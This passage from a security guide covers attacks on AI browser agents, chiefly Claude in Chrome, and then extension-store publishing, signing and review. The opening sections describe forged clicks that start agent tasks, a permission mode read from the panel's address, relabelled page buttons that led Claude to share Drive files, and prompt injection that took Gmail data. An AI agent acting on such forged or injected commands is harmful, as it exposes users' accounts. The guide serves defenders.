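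Manifold reported both issues on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the forged clicks under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Yet it marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold checked version 1.0.80 and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed both findings.

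Anthropic dismissed the finding about the panel's address, saying the extension sets the permission mode this way only for tasks the user has already agreed to run unattended. That is a reasonable argument for giving the issue a low priority, but not for leaving the code as it is. LayerX had found a way to open an unrestricted panel only weeks earlier, and another such flaw could make the forged click work silently for every user.

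### Since July

Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* lists version 1.0.105, dated 4 November 2026, and 21 million users. No one has publicly confirmed that any version after 1.0.80 checks for real clicks or has stopped reading the mode from the address. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes further research into extensions that manipulate agents. Claude in Chrome was again among the affected agents.

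Anthropic has changed the permission modes, however. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists three.

| Current mode | Former name | What happens before Claude acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user approves each action or, in the older side panel, a plan for the whole task |
| Automatically approve | None | Claude checks each action for safety, blocks unsafe ones and sometimes asks the user |
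| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nothing pauses or automatically checks the action |

The automatic mode is the default in the current side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Manifold's scores cover only the two older modes.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that, in automatic mode, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that doesn't match. Anthropic tested the classifier, together with a filter for suspicious web content, against instructions hidden in pages and emails. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

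If the extension accepts a forged request to go through the user's Gmail, the classifier compares Claude's actions with that request, and opening Gmail matches it. The classifier might still stop something plainly harmful later in the task. Anthropic's published results don't cover forged requests, so they give little reason to expect the automatic mode to catch one.

Users can reduce the risk by choosing "Manually approve" and removing extensions that have access to claude.ai. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also suggests running Claude in a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to sensitive accounts. Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile, so a profile with only Claude installed has no other extension that could forge a command.

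### Designing the command channel

A developer should start by listing every route by which a command can reach the agent, including content scripts, programs connected through native messaging, and the web addresses of the extension's own pages. The "externally_connectable" entry governs only messages sent directly from outside the extension. Manifold's forged click came through the Claude extension's own content script, which watched the page and passed clicks on to the rest of the extension, so allowing fewer outside senders would not have stopped it.

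The next step is to remove as many senders as possible. Many agents need no commands from web pages at all, because the user can type in the side panel. LayerX recommends admitting trusted extension identifiers instead of website origins. This is safer when the commands really do come from another extension, although a sideloaded copy can carry a borrowed identifier, as the Comet demonstration showed. If a website has to start tasks, the developer can give that job to a single address that does nothing else:

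```json
"externally_connectable": {
  "ids": [],
  "matches": ["https://start.agent.example/*"]
}
```

The page at this address should contain only the developer's own code, with no third-party CAPTCHA, advertising or analytics. The background worker should check again that the sender's origin exactly matches the expected one, and reject messages from embedded frames. An extension with access to all sites can still run on this page, but one with access only to the agent's chat site cannot.

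Each command should name a fixed task. The page sends something like "show-tour", and the extension looks up the task's wording in its own package. If the task needs a detail, such as a language, the page should choose from a short list, because an attacker can write instructions in even one free-text field.

Developers need to choose the tasks as carefully as the format. Three of Anthropic's nine tasks involved private accounts, where a forged click would have done far more harm than one on a practice prompt. A demonstration for new users can use a sample inbox, and tasks that use the real inbox should start only from the side panel.

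When a click on a page starts a task, the extension should check that the browser has labelled the click as a person's. Manifold says this would take one extra line of code. Developers should not rely on this check alone, because another extension can disguise the agent's button as something the user wants to press, and the resulting click is genuine. Extensions with the "debugger" permission can also simulate clicks that the browser labels as real. It is safer if a click on the page only opens the side panel and displays the task, which the user then starts with a second click inside the panel.

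Approval prompts belong in the panel too, or in another window that the extension controls. The Dispatch test described earlier succeeded partly because Claude's "Allow" buttons appeared on the claude.ai page, where the malicious extension could click them. Weizman, who found the Gemini panel flaw, concludes more generally in *ThisBash Escape* that a signed-in web session is not evidence that the user authorised a command.

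This applies wherever the user can approve an action. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that users can start a session in the browser and continue it on the web or in the desktop and mobile apps. If the web version accepts approvals for the same session, protecting the side panel no longer helps. Weizman says that Cowork sessions allow the same attack as Dispatch, but he has not yet published a test.

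Finally, the extension should keep the permission mode in its own storage and change it only after a click on its settings page. Manifold recommends opening every panel in the asking mode. Scheduled tasks, which Anthropic gave as the reason for its design, can work without putting the mode in the panel's address. When the user creates a task, the extension can store what that task may do, then look this up when the task runs. An attacker who opened a panel with a made-up address would get the asking mode.

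### A one-time approval

LayerX traces the "Yes, proceed" problem to approvals that were not tied to any particular action. It recommends approvals that each cover one action and work only once. The following design is one way to build them.

Suppose Sam asks an agent to email a contract to a client, Maria. When the email is ready, the extension's background worker creates a record:

```json
{
  "id": "c81f07d2",
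  "action": "send_email",
  "target": {
    "from": "sam@firm.example",
    "to": ["maria@client.example"],
    "bcc": []
  },
  "content_hash": "5e0b94a7...",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T14:32:00Z"
}
```

(A real identifier would be longer and random, and the hash is shortened here.) The side panel shows Sam the addresses, the full text and the attached contract. If he clicks "Send", the worker marks the record as approved. Just before sending, the worker recalculates the same values from the outgoing email and sends it only if they all match and the time limit has not passed. Otherwise, it asks Sam again.

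Each field stops a different misuse of Sam's approval.

| Field | Misuse it stops |
|---|---|
| Identifier, valid once | Sending Maria the same email fifty times |
| Action | Using approval to save a draft as approval to send it |
| Target | Adding the attacker's address as a hidden recipient, or sending from another of Sam's accounts |
| Content hash | Replacing the contract with a different file after Sam has read it |
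| Expiry | Saving an unused approval until Sam has left his desk |

The hash has to cover the subject, the text and the contents of every attachment, in a fixed format that marks where each part ends. If it covered only an attachment's name, an attacker could substitute a different file with the same name. The worker should delete the record before it sends the email, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the record. If sending then fails, Sam has to approve the email again, which is a minor nuisance.

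The language model must not be able to mark a record as approved. It can propose an email, but only a click in the panel counts as consent, so repeating "Yes, proceed" in the chat does not approve it. Chrome may unload the worker while Sam is reading. The worker can keep pending records in storage that web pages and content scripts can't reach, or discard them and ask again. If the extension sends an approval to another program, such as a desktop app, it should sign the approval so that the program can detect changes. A record that stays inside the worker needs no signature.

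Asking people to approve every scroll and click this way could produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. The full record suits actions with lasting effects, such as sending, sharing, buying, deleting and installing. Reading has no content to hash in advance, so its approval can name the site and the task and expire when the task ends. Claude's manual mode offers both "Allow this time only" and "Allow all for this website". The second option is more convenient, but a forged task on the same site could then use that approval.

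### Secrets in the page

LayerX also suggests using authentication tokens, such as signed requests, between the web page and the agent extension. The page would attach a secret value or signature to each command, and the agent would reject commands without one.

Authenticating commands with a token or signature fails against a malicious extension whose script runs in the page's main world. That script can read a token that the page's own scripts can read. If the browser stores a signing key in a form that scripts can use but not copy, the malicious script can have the browser sign its own command. Moving the signing to the developer's server doesn't help either, because the script can send the server a request from the user's signed-in session, and the server can't distinguish it from a request by the page.

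Tokens can keep out other websites and subdomains. A token available only on the main claude.ai page would have stopped ShadowPrompt, but the exact origin check also stopped it and is simpler. Neither would have stopped ClaudeBleed. The developer therefore has to assume that a command from a web page could come from any extension with access to that page, and let the command start only actions that would be safe if it did.

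### Altered labels

One-time approvals have their own weakness because the extension must determine what an action will do. An agent that clicks buttons often infers this from the page.

In LayerX's tests, Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders. The researchers then removed warning words such as "private" from the page, renamed the "Share" button "Request feedback", and told Claude to click it. Claude clicked it and shared the file with an outsider. An approval prompt based on Claude's reading would have asked the user to allow a click on "Request feedback". Even if every field in the record had matched, the user would have unknowingly approved sharing the file.

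The extension can avoid this for services that offer an API. It sends the service a direct instruction to share a given file with a given address, and shows the user those same values. Where the agent has to use the web page, an extension with the "debugger" permission could pause the outgoing request and read the recipient from it. This takes more work to maintain, because websites change the format of their requests without notice. If the extension can't determine what a button does, it should tell the user and leave the click to them.

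An extension that can alter Drive's pages could probably press the "Share" button itself, so misleading Claude gives it little extra power. The weakness matters more when attackers can only supply text for the agent to read. The Cloud Security Alliance describes PleaseFix, a group of flaws in five agentic browsers that researchers disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. With Claude in Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox led to the theft of Gmail data and the sharing of the victim's Google Drive. The request came from the real user, so checking the sender would not have stopped the attack. Requiring separate approval for sharing could have interrupted it, if the extension recognised the action as sharing.

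## Protecting the build and upload of an extension

Anyone who can release an update to an agent extension can remove its sender checks and approval prompts. The publisher therefore has to secure its store account, the credentials used to upload new versions, and the computers that build the extension.

### The store account

Developers must turn on two-step verification before publishing or updating an extension, according to Google's *Two step verification*. But some second steps are easy to steal. VPNCentral's *Fake Chrome Web Store Copyright Notices Target Extension Developers* describes a phishing site that asks a developer for an extension's identifier and copies the extension's name and icon from its public listing. The site then shows a copyright complaint with a 48-hour deadline and a fake Google login window drawn inside the page. A developer who types a password and a texted code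 into this window may give both to the attacker. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this because it works only on Google's real domain.

Louw (2025) warns in *Guide to secure browser extension deployment* that phishing kits often request the weakest login method an account still allows, so the publisher should remove passwords and texted codes where it can. The publisher also needs a way to recover its account. One developer in a forum thread had been locked out for more than five weeks because the account's recovery phone number no longer worked. Dunk (2026), replying for Google in *Featured Extension Locked in 2FA Loop*, said the forum could not help. Two hardware keys, kept in different places, and a second administrator make such a lockout much less likely.

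Strong login protections did not stop the attack on Cyberhaven. The employee who authorised the malicious application had two-step verification and Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter setting for high-risk accounts, but Cyberhaven (2024) reports that no second-step prompt appeared. Two-step verification confirms who is signing in, and the employee was already signed in. Google's label for unverified applications is also an unreliable warning. Google's *API Reference* explains that Google may leave applications that can write to the store unverified, because developers mostly create them for their own extensions.

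The publisher can instead block the account from authorising outside applications. A Google Workspace administrator can set this for company accounts, which is a good reason not to publish from a personal Gmail account.

Louw works for Push Security, which sells protection for login accounts and publishes its own extension in three stores. He recommends that developers have no everyday access to the store and that an automated system handle normal releases. For rare jobs, such as rewriting the store description, a developer uses a second account that stays disabled until an administrator enables it. The account accepts only a hardware key for login and cannot authorise any application. An attacker would have to target the developer during the few minutes a year when the account is active. Louw also suggests keeping developers off the public support address, which is where Cyberhaven's phishing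 email arrived.

Other employees may still need to see the listing or its statistics. *Empower your team with expanded roles in the Developer Dashboard* (Bay, 2026) describes four roles that Google introduced for members of a publisher in April 2026. Viewers can only read. Item managers can upload and publish, Editors can also change publisher settings, and Admins can also manage members. Louw had asked for separate permissions to upload and to publish, so that a release would need two people, but none of the new roles separates them. Google made all existing ordinary members Editors, so publishers with older accounts should check whether some members need only the Viewer role.

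### Upload credentials

An automated release system needs a credential for the store's API. One option is a refresh token, which a person creates by signing in and approving access once. The system exchanges it for access tokens, which last an hour in the example in Google's *Use the Chrome Web Store API*. The other option is a service account, a Google account for programs instead of people. According to Google's *Use a service account with the Chrome Web Store API*, the release system can use the account with a downloaded key file or obtain short-lived tokens without one. Short-lived tokens are safer because a thief has little time to use a stolen one, whereas a key file can remain useful for months.

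Either credential covers every extension the publisher owns. In October 2025 a developer asked Google for separate service accounts for test and production extensions. Dunk (2025) replied in *PSA* that a service account gets access to the entire publisher and that narrower access was not on the roadmap. An attacker who obtains a credential leaked from a small experimental project can therefore replace the publisher's most popular extension.

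The publisher can limit this by moving its most sensitive extension to a separate publisher account. Google allows each developer to create one additional publisher (*Share ownership*). New publishers start with room for two extensions and can request more (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*). Agencies that publish for several clients should have a separate publisher for each one, according to the documentation for Extension.js, a tool for building extensions.

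A publisher who replaces a credential also has to delete the old one. Otherwise, a stolen copy of it may still work.

### Verified uploads

Before May 2025, anyone with access to a publisher's dashboard or API credential could upload a package, and Google would sign it. Publishers can now require a second signature made with a key that Google does not hold. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) and *Update your Chrome Web Store item* describe the procedure.

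1. The publisher generates an RSA key pair (RSA is a common signature method) and keeps the private key.
2. On the dashboard's "Package" tab, it opts in and gives Google the public key.
3. For each release, it packs the extension as a CRX file signed with the private key and uploads it.
4. The store checks the signature against the public key. It rejects unsigned packages and those signed with any other key.
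5. If the signature is correct, Google repackages the extension and signs it with the store's own private key, which Google has held all along. The extension keeps its identifier, and Chrome accepts the update because of Google's signature.

Jebibot (2025), in *Uploading CRX via Chrome Web Store API*, reported that the store rejected a signed file with an error saying a CRX package was required. The API determined the file type from the file name, so the upload script has to send a name ending in ".crx".

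This form of upload signing was introduced after the Cyberhaven attack, but more than seven months before an attacker uploaded the malicious version of Trust Wallet. There appear to be no public figures on how many publishers use it.

Google's instructions do not cover replacing a lost or stolen signing key. A publisher that loses its only copy might be unable to release a security fix until Google helps, so it should keep a backup offline. It is also unclear whether an attacker who controls the dashboard could register a new public key or opt out of the check. The store's API has no documented function for either, so a thief with only an upload credential should not be able to bypass the check. A publisher can try both changes on an unimportant extension to see what Google requires.

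Requiring signed uploads does not protect an extension if the signing key is stored with the upload credential. If Trust Wallet had kept a signing key among the GitHub secrets that leaked, the attacker could have signed the malicious version before uploading it.

A key management service can sign files without releasing the private key. UGRC's *Unlock secure automated code signing with Google Cloud KMS* (2025) describes how Utah's state mapping agency does this for Windows programs it builds on GitHub. An attacker who gains control of the build can't copy the key but may be able to request a signature for a malicious program, so a person should approve each signature. Chrome's packing command expects the key as a file, so using a key service takes some extra programming. A small publisher may find it easier to sign on a separate computer used only for signing.

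### From source code to package

A signing key does not protect users from a package that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. Most extensions include libraries written by other people, and those libraries may include others. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the outbreak that reached Trust Wallet used altered npm packages that ran code during installation and stole credentials from developers' computers.

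A lockfile reduces this risk by listing the exact version and hash of every library, including the libraries' own dependencies. The build stops if a download doesn't match, so new versions enter the extension only when a developer changes the lockfile. Waiting a few days before making that change gives others time to discover a malicious release. The developer should also turn off installation scripts, the small programs that npm packages can run during setup. A lockfile doesn't protect against a version that was already malicious when it was added.

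The build should also run on a fresh machine that has no signing key, upload credential or access to other projects. A malicious library can still alter the package there, but it has no credentials to steal. A separate job then uploads the finished package.

To show that a package came from this build, the publisher can use provenance records in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. Each record contains the package's hash and identifies the build service and the source code it used. SLSA defines three build levels:

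- At level 1, the record exists, but anyone who controls the build could forge it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

Before signing a package, the publisher checks that the provenance record matches the package's hash and names the source code version the team approved. But the Chrome Web Store does not require a provenance record, so someone who steals an upload credential could skip this check. The publisher therefore has to combine provenance with verified uploads and sign only packages whose records it has checked.

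An SLSA record is only as reliable as the build service. Reproducible builds let the publisher check the service, because building the same source code with the same tools produces an identical file. A second person builds the extension on another machine and compares hashes. A mismatch may mean that someone tampered with one of the machines, but the cause is usually harmless, such as a different build time or file order. The team has to remove these variations first, or it will learn to ignore mismatches.

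Outsiders can also compare the store's copy of an extension with its public source code, but they have to compare individual files. The hash of the whole package will differ because Google repackages the extension, adding its own list of file hashes and putting an update address in the manifest.

Of the extension stores, Mozilla's comes closest to requiring reproducible builds. Developers often use tools that combine and shorten their code, which makes it hard to read. Mozilla requires these developers to submit the original source and build instructions so that a reviewer can rebuild the extension and compare the result. Chrome's store accepts shortened code without the original source. Louw wrote in January 2025 that Firefox updates go out immediately, so Mozilla's reviewer may find a problem only after users have the new version.

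### Approval, rollout and rollback

Louw's release process also requires two people. A developer's change reaches the release branch (the copy of the source code that the build system uses) only after a colleague approves it. Developers cannot change this rule or read the upload credential. An attacker therefore has to take over two accounts at once, which is much harder in a small team where people know each other's work. A developer who works alone has to rely more on a separate signing computer.

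By default, Chrome's store publishes a version as soon as it passes review. The publisher can instead hold an approved version for up to 30 days and release it when someone is available to watch for problems. Google's *Introducing a new Chrome Web Store API* (2025) announced an API that gives automated systems this option too. Holding releases would not stop an attacker who has the upload credential, because the attacker can choose to publish immediately.

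The same API lets a script check which version is waiting for review and cancel the submission. Louw recommends an alert whenever the store publishes a version that the publisher's system did not release. Checking the review queue as well could catch a malicious upload before any user receives it. The versions attackers uploaded of the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions both had to pass Google's review, so the publishers had some time to notice them.

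For extensions with more than 10,000 weekly active users, the publisher can send an update to a small percentage of users first and raise the percentage later without another review, but can't choose which users get it first. Brunot (2026) asked in *Staged rollout to 5%* whether a publisher could fix the old version for the other 95% in the meantime. Another developer, Simeon Vincent, replied that any fix needs a higher version number than the new release, and suggested testing large changes in a separate beta extension. Staged rollout limits the damage from the publisher's own mistakes, including an unnoticed malicious library, but doesn't protect against a thief with the upload credential, who can set the rollout to 100%.

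If a bad version is published, the publisher should first revoke any stolen credential so that the attacker can't upload another. The publisher can then republish the previous version under a higher version number. Google's *Rollback a published Chrome Web Store item* states that this needs no review and that the old version is live in the store within a minute, though browsers still install it on their normal update schedule. Chrome can roll back only to the version published immediately before the current one, so if the attacker released two malicious versions, the first rollback restores the earlier one and a second rollback restores the later one. In that case, the publisher has to submit a clean package for review, and *Secure, test, and publish* advises keeping the last good package for this purpose.

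The publisher of a Firefox extension can immediately disable a bad version and roll back to an earlier approved one. By default, browsers receive the earlier version within 24 hours, according to Mozilla's *Roll back to a previous version of your add-on*.

### Transferring an extension

In the forum thread *I would like to transfert the ownership of a google extension*, Morgaut (2019) wanted to hand an extension to a colleague. Another participant explained that developers had to ask Google to make the transfer. With the present roles, a publisher can avoid a transfer by inviting the colleague as a member. A seller could also hand over every extension under a publisher by making the buyer an Admin and then leaving.

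A new owner should remove the former members, replace the upload credentials and signing key, and rebuild the current version from the source code it received. If the result differs from the version in the store, the seller may have left something out. The seller should tell users about the sale before the buyer releases anything, so they can decide whether to keep the extension.

### One release from start to finish

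Suppose a team of four releases version 5.1 of the page summariser described earlier. The last column shows which of the five routes of entry each step would close or narrow.

| Step | What the team does | Effect on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the accounts | Uses hardware keys, blocks outside applications and disables store accounts between uses | Closes most ways of phishing the store account |
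| 2. Approve the change | A second developer reads the code and compares the new manifest with the old one | May expose data collection that one employee added alone |
| 3. Build | Installs locked libraries on a fresh machine without credentials | Makes it harder to steal the upload key |
| 4. Rebuild and compare | Builds again on another machine and checks the SLSA record | None, but can reveal a tampered build machine |
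| 5. Sign | Signs the checked package on a separate computer | Blocks uploads through a phished authorisation or stolen upload key |
| 6. Upload | Uses a short-lived token and holds the approved version | Leaves a thief less time to use a stolen credential |
| 7. Release | Sends the update to 5% of users, tests the store's copy in a clean browser profile, then raises the percentage | None, but limits the harm from mistakes |
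| 8. Watch the store | Sends an alert about any version the team did not submit | Shortens attacks through a phished account or stolen key |

None of these steps stops an owner, or someone who buys the extension, from spying on users, because they control the accounts and the signing key and can order the second developer to approve data collection. Public source code and reproducible builds would let outsiders who read the code find the added data collection code.

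### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. Its other main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

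The Act applies to software supplied on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, wherever the publisher is based. It covers paid extensions, and it can cover free ones if the publisher makes money from users' personal data. It generally doesn't cover extensions from hobbyists who earn nothing from them. The reporting requirement also covers products that were already on the market in September.

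According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, while routine bugs do not have to be reported. A covered publisher whose account or upload key an attacker used to release spyware would therefore have to report it. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
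| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | Within 14 days after a fix is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

The publisher files each report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the report goes to both ENISA and a national response team. The publisher can send the early warning before it finishes investigating. Trust Wallet learned of the thefts on 25 December, so its early warning would have been due the next day if the duty had applied to it. A publisher can prepare by deciding who files the reports, including on holidays, and by keeping upload logs and a copy of every released package.

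The publisher also has to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The Act does not set a deadline in hours for this.

Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Act calls stewards, have a narrower duty. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), it applies only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The duty comes from a separate article that applies from December 2027, so ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page describes it as starting "once applicable".

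## What the store and the browser check before an extension runs

Version 5.1 of the page summariser must pass two sets of checks after the team uploads it. The store first reviews the extension and decides whether to publish it. The user's browser then checks the signatures on the downloaded package.

### How the stores review extensions

Google combines automated checks with human review. *Chrome Web Store review process* explains that every submission goes through the same system, regardless of how long the developer has been publishing or how many people use the extension. Reviewers may look more closely at new developers, new extensions, requests for dangerous permissions and significant code changes. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. Reviews take longer when an extension requests access to all websites, because reviewers have to confirm that it needs each powerful permission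 and uses it properly. Long or hard-to-read code also slows review. Google bans obfuscation, which deliberately disguises what code does, but accepts shortened code.

The summariser's update should get through review quickly because it comes from an established publisher, requests access to one site and contains little code. A hijacked version that requested access to all sites would attract more attention, but a few added lines that stayed within the existing permissions might not. Google's review approved the malicious versions of both the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions.

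Google also re-examines published extensions periodically, after a user complaint, or when a newly submitted version contains a violation. Its response depends on what it finds.

| Finding | Store listing | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violation | Stays up while the publisher fixes the problem, usually within 7 to 30 days | Keep working and updating |
| More serious violation | Google removes it at once | Keep working for several weeks, after which Chrome disables them if the publisher has not fixed the problem; users can turn them back on |
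| Malware or another extreme violation | Google removes it at once | Chrome disables them, and users cannot turn them back on |

An extension can therefore disappear from the store while existing users go on running it for weeks without a warning.

Outsiders know less about the other two stores. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) notes that neither Microsoft nor Mozilla publishes its reasons for removing extensions. Microsoft often removes many extensions from the Edge store on a single day, which suggests automated enforcement. In June 2026 it took down 119 extensions that hid malware in images and fonts, where a reviewer who reads only the scripts would miss it. Users had downloaded them 2.6 million times since 2021, according to *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions* (Hale, 2026).

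Mozilla may review a Firefox update only after users have it. In *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025), researchers built malicious extensions and compared how the Chrome and Firefox stores handled them. Chrome's store was stricter, flagging cookie theft, keystroke logging and direct changes to pages. Malicious extensions got past Firefox's store more easily, especially when the researchers hid the harmful code inside an extension that seemed useful. However, at least one also passed Chrome's review and stayed in the store. Tests like this can show that a weakness exists, but they don't measure how often real attackers get through.

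### How long malicious extensions stay listed

The largest measurement, *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024), used daily records of the store from July 2020 to May 2023. It identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed as malware, on average 380 days after their last update. Together they had 280 million users, counting a person once for each of these extensions they had installed.

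Hsu and colleagues call the 380-day average a lower bound because an extension may already have been malicious before its last update. The average also leaves out malware Google had not yet found. But the count may be too high for some extensions. TeleApp was last updated in December 2013, and Google labelled it malware eight and a half years later, in June 2022. It may have been harmless for much of that time if its behaviour depended on a server that later changed.

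Mass-produced extensions also strongly affect these figures. One developer, whose products included new-tab pages with wallpaper, accounted for 1,041 removals, about a tenth of the total. The average therefore does not show how quickly Google finds a hijacked version of a popular extension, which customers and the real owner also watch.

User ratings did not help people avoid the malware. More than half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for harmless extensions. Permissions were a somewhat better clue. Malicious extensions typically requested four API permissions, compared with one for harmless extensions. But malicious extensions seldom requested access to all sites. Many listed dozens of Google addresses instead, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that the extensions' developers did this to avoid the closer review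 that requesting access to all sites brings.

The researchers also found that Google could have caught some extensions sooner by comparing their code. Nine screenshot tools shared an identical background script. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, each on a different date between January and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found the same problem on a larger scale, with 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembling ones that Google had already vetted.

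An extension removed from one store can stay available in another. Chaudhry and colleagues took extensions that Google had removed as malware and compared their code structure with that of versions in the Edge store. They inspected the closest matches by hand and confirmed that 13 Edge extensions were malicious. Eleven of these, with almost 134,000 users, were still available when the study period ended in March 2025. They had remained on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed them from Chrome's store.

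One extension, a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users", sent the user's Facebook cookies to an outside server every two days. Its publisher updated it twice on Edge shortly after Google removed the Chrome version. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions to Microsoft, which removed five within a day. Microsoft could evidently act fast once it knew about these extensions, and it could have found them earlier with little effort by checking Google's public removals.

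Most of this research depends on Google's malware labels, which are not perfectly reliable. Chaudhry and colleagues could not find malicious behaviour in some of the extensions that Google had labelled malware. Among extensions that had returned to Chrome's store, they also counted 104 that Google had removed as malware at some point. Some of these returns may have corrected mistaken removals, but Google did not publish enough information to tell.

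### Why accurate detectors still raise mostly false alarms

Ordinary antivirus software is little use for detecting malicious extensions. *Did I Vet You Before?* found that antimalware engines recognised only 1% of the extensions Google had labelled malware. Researchers have therefore trained detectors specifically for extensions.

Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, trained three detectors on 7,140 malicious extensions and 63,598 harmless ones. The detectors were up to 98% accurate in laboratory tests. The researchers then ran them on 35,462 newer extensions from the Chrome store. The detectors flagged more than 1,000 as probably malicious, and the researchers eventually identified 68 malicious extensions that Google's review had missed. Detection was difficult partly because attackers and honest developers had both changed how they wrote code, so the newer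 extensions differed from those in the training data.

Even without such changes, a detector produces many false alarms when malicious extensions are rare. Suppose a store receives 100,000 updates, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
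| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are correct, or about 9%. If a person needs half an hour to check each alert, checking them all takes 547 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. A store that automatically rejected every flagged update would block about ten honest publishers for each malicious one.

Catching all 100 malicious updates would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to almost half, and so would using the same detector on a group of updates in which 1% were malicious instead of 0.1%. The second result is a good reason for Google to concentrate on new developers and powerful permissions, but that focus gives less protection against someone who hijacks an established extension.

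Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, studied a risky group, extensions that mention AI in their name or description. They collected 5,551 of these released between 1 January and 15 September 2025. They looked for warning signs in each developer's history, the code and the extension's network traffic, then reviewed the suspicious extensions by hand. They found 154 malicious extensions that no one had reported before, nearly 3% of the collection.

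The researchers added 187 extensions from earlier public reports, bringing the total to 341. Of these, 29 imitated or advertised generative AI. The paper says in one place that the researchers discovered all 29 themselves, but in its list, more than half are credited to earlier reports. The paper doesn't say how many extensions they had to check by hand, so we can't calculate the false-alarm rate.

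One of the 29, DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant, shows why stores have to review updates as carefully as first submissions. Its first two versions were harmless, but version 3.0.1 contacted a known malicious server while still working as a chat assistant. The publisher had scrambled the 8,000-line background script again for this release, so a comparison with the previous version showed changes almost everywhere, which made the new server address hard to spot.

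Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, is harder to judge. It sent the text of each email to its server as soon as the user opened the email, including a login code in the researchers' test. Seetharam and colleagues classify this as data theft. But the extension advertised email summaries, and a legitimate summariser might send the same text to its server. A reviewer who sees the transfer still can't tell what the company does with the emails afterwards.

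### What a CRX3 package contains

Once the store approves version 5.1, Google packages it in the CRX3 format, which Chrome also uses to deliver its language model. Chromium's *crx3.proto* (2017) defines the format. The file opens with the characters "Cr24", the format version and the length of the header. The header follows, and after it a ZIP archive with the extension's own files. The header contains:

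- one or more "proofs", each consisting of a public key and a signature made with the matching private key
- the extension's identity, which is 16 bytes long and which every signature covers
- a separately signed list of file hashes, which Chrome uses after installation.

An extension from the store needs two proofs. One of them, the developer proof, is made with the extension's own key. Despite its name, this proof normally comes from Google, which holds the private key. The publisher's upload key is separate. The extension's identity is the first 128 bits of the SHA-256 hash of its public key, which Chrome displays as 32 letters from a to p, each representing four bits. An attacker would have to try about 2^128 keys to find another with the same identity, far more than any computer could.

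Google creates the store proof with a key that it uses for the whole store. Chromium's code calls this proof the "publisher proof", where "publisher" means the store.

### How Chrome checks the package

Chromium's *crx_verifier.cc* (2017), the code that performs the check, works roughly as follows.

1. It reads the header and rejects the package if the header contains the bytes that mark the end of a ZIP archive. These could confuse the program that unpacks the files.
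2. It calculates an identity from each public key in the header and looks for one that matches the identity the package declares.
3. It looks for the store's key by comparing each key's hash with a value built into the browser.
4. It verifies every signature against the declared identity and the whole archive. A single bad signature is enough to reject the package.
5. If the browser already has an expected hash for the complete file, it compares that as well.

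The hash of the store's key is built into the browser, so someone who takes over the download server can't simply replace the key along with the package.

After unpacking an extension, Chrome checks its files against the signed list of file hashes when it loads them, and disables the extension if they don't match. Investigators used the same list to establish that ModHeader's hidden code had come from the store.

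The checks catch different kinds of tampering.

| What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the package during download | The signatures no longer match |
| Builds a package with their own key but declares the summariser's identity | No key in the header matches that identity |
| Builds a package with their own key and identity, and offers it as a store extension | The store proof is missing |
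| Edits one of the summariser's scripts on the user's disk | The file no longer matches the signed list |
| Uploads spyware through the publisher's store account | **None of these checks**, if the store accepts the upload |

### How Firefox's signing differs

Mozilla signs every extension for the standard version of Firefox, including those that publishers distribute from their own websites, and the browser will not install an extension without this signature. Publishers have no signing key. They choose the extension's ID, which often looks like an email address, and Mozilla's signature ties that ID to the files.

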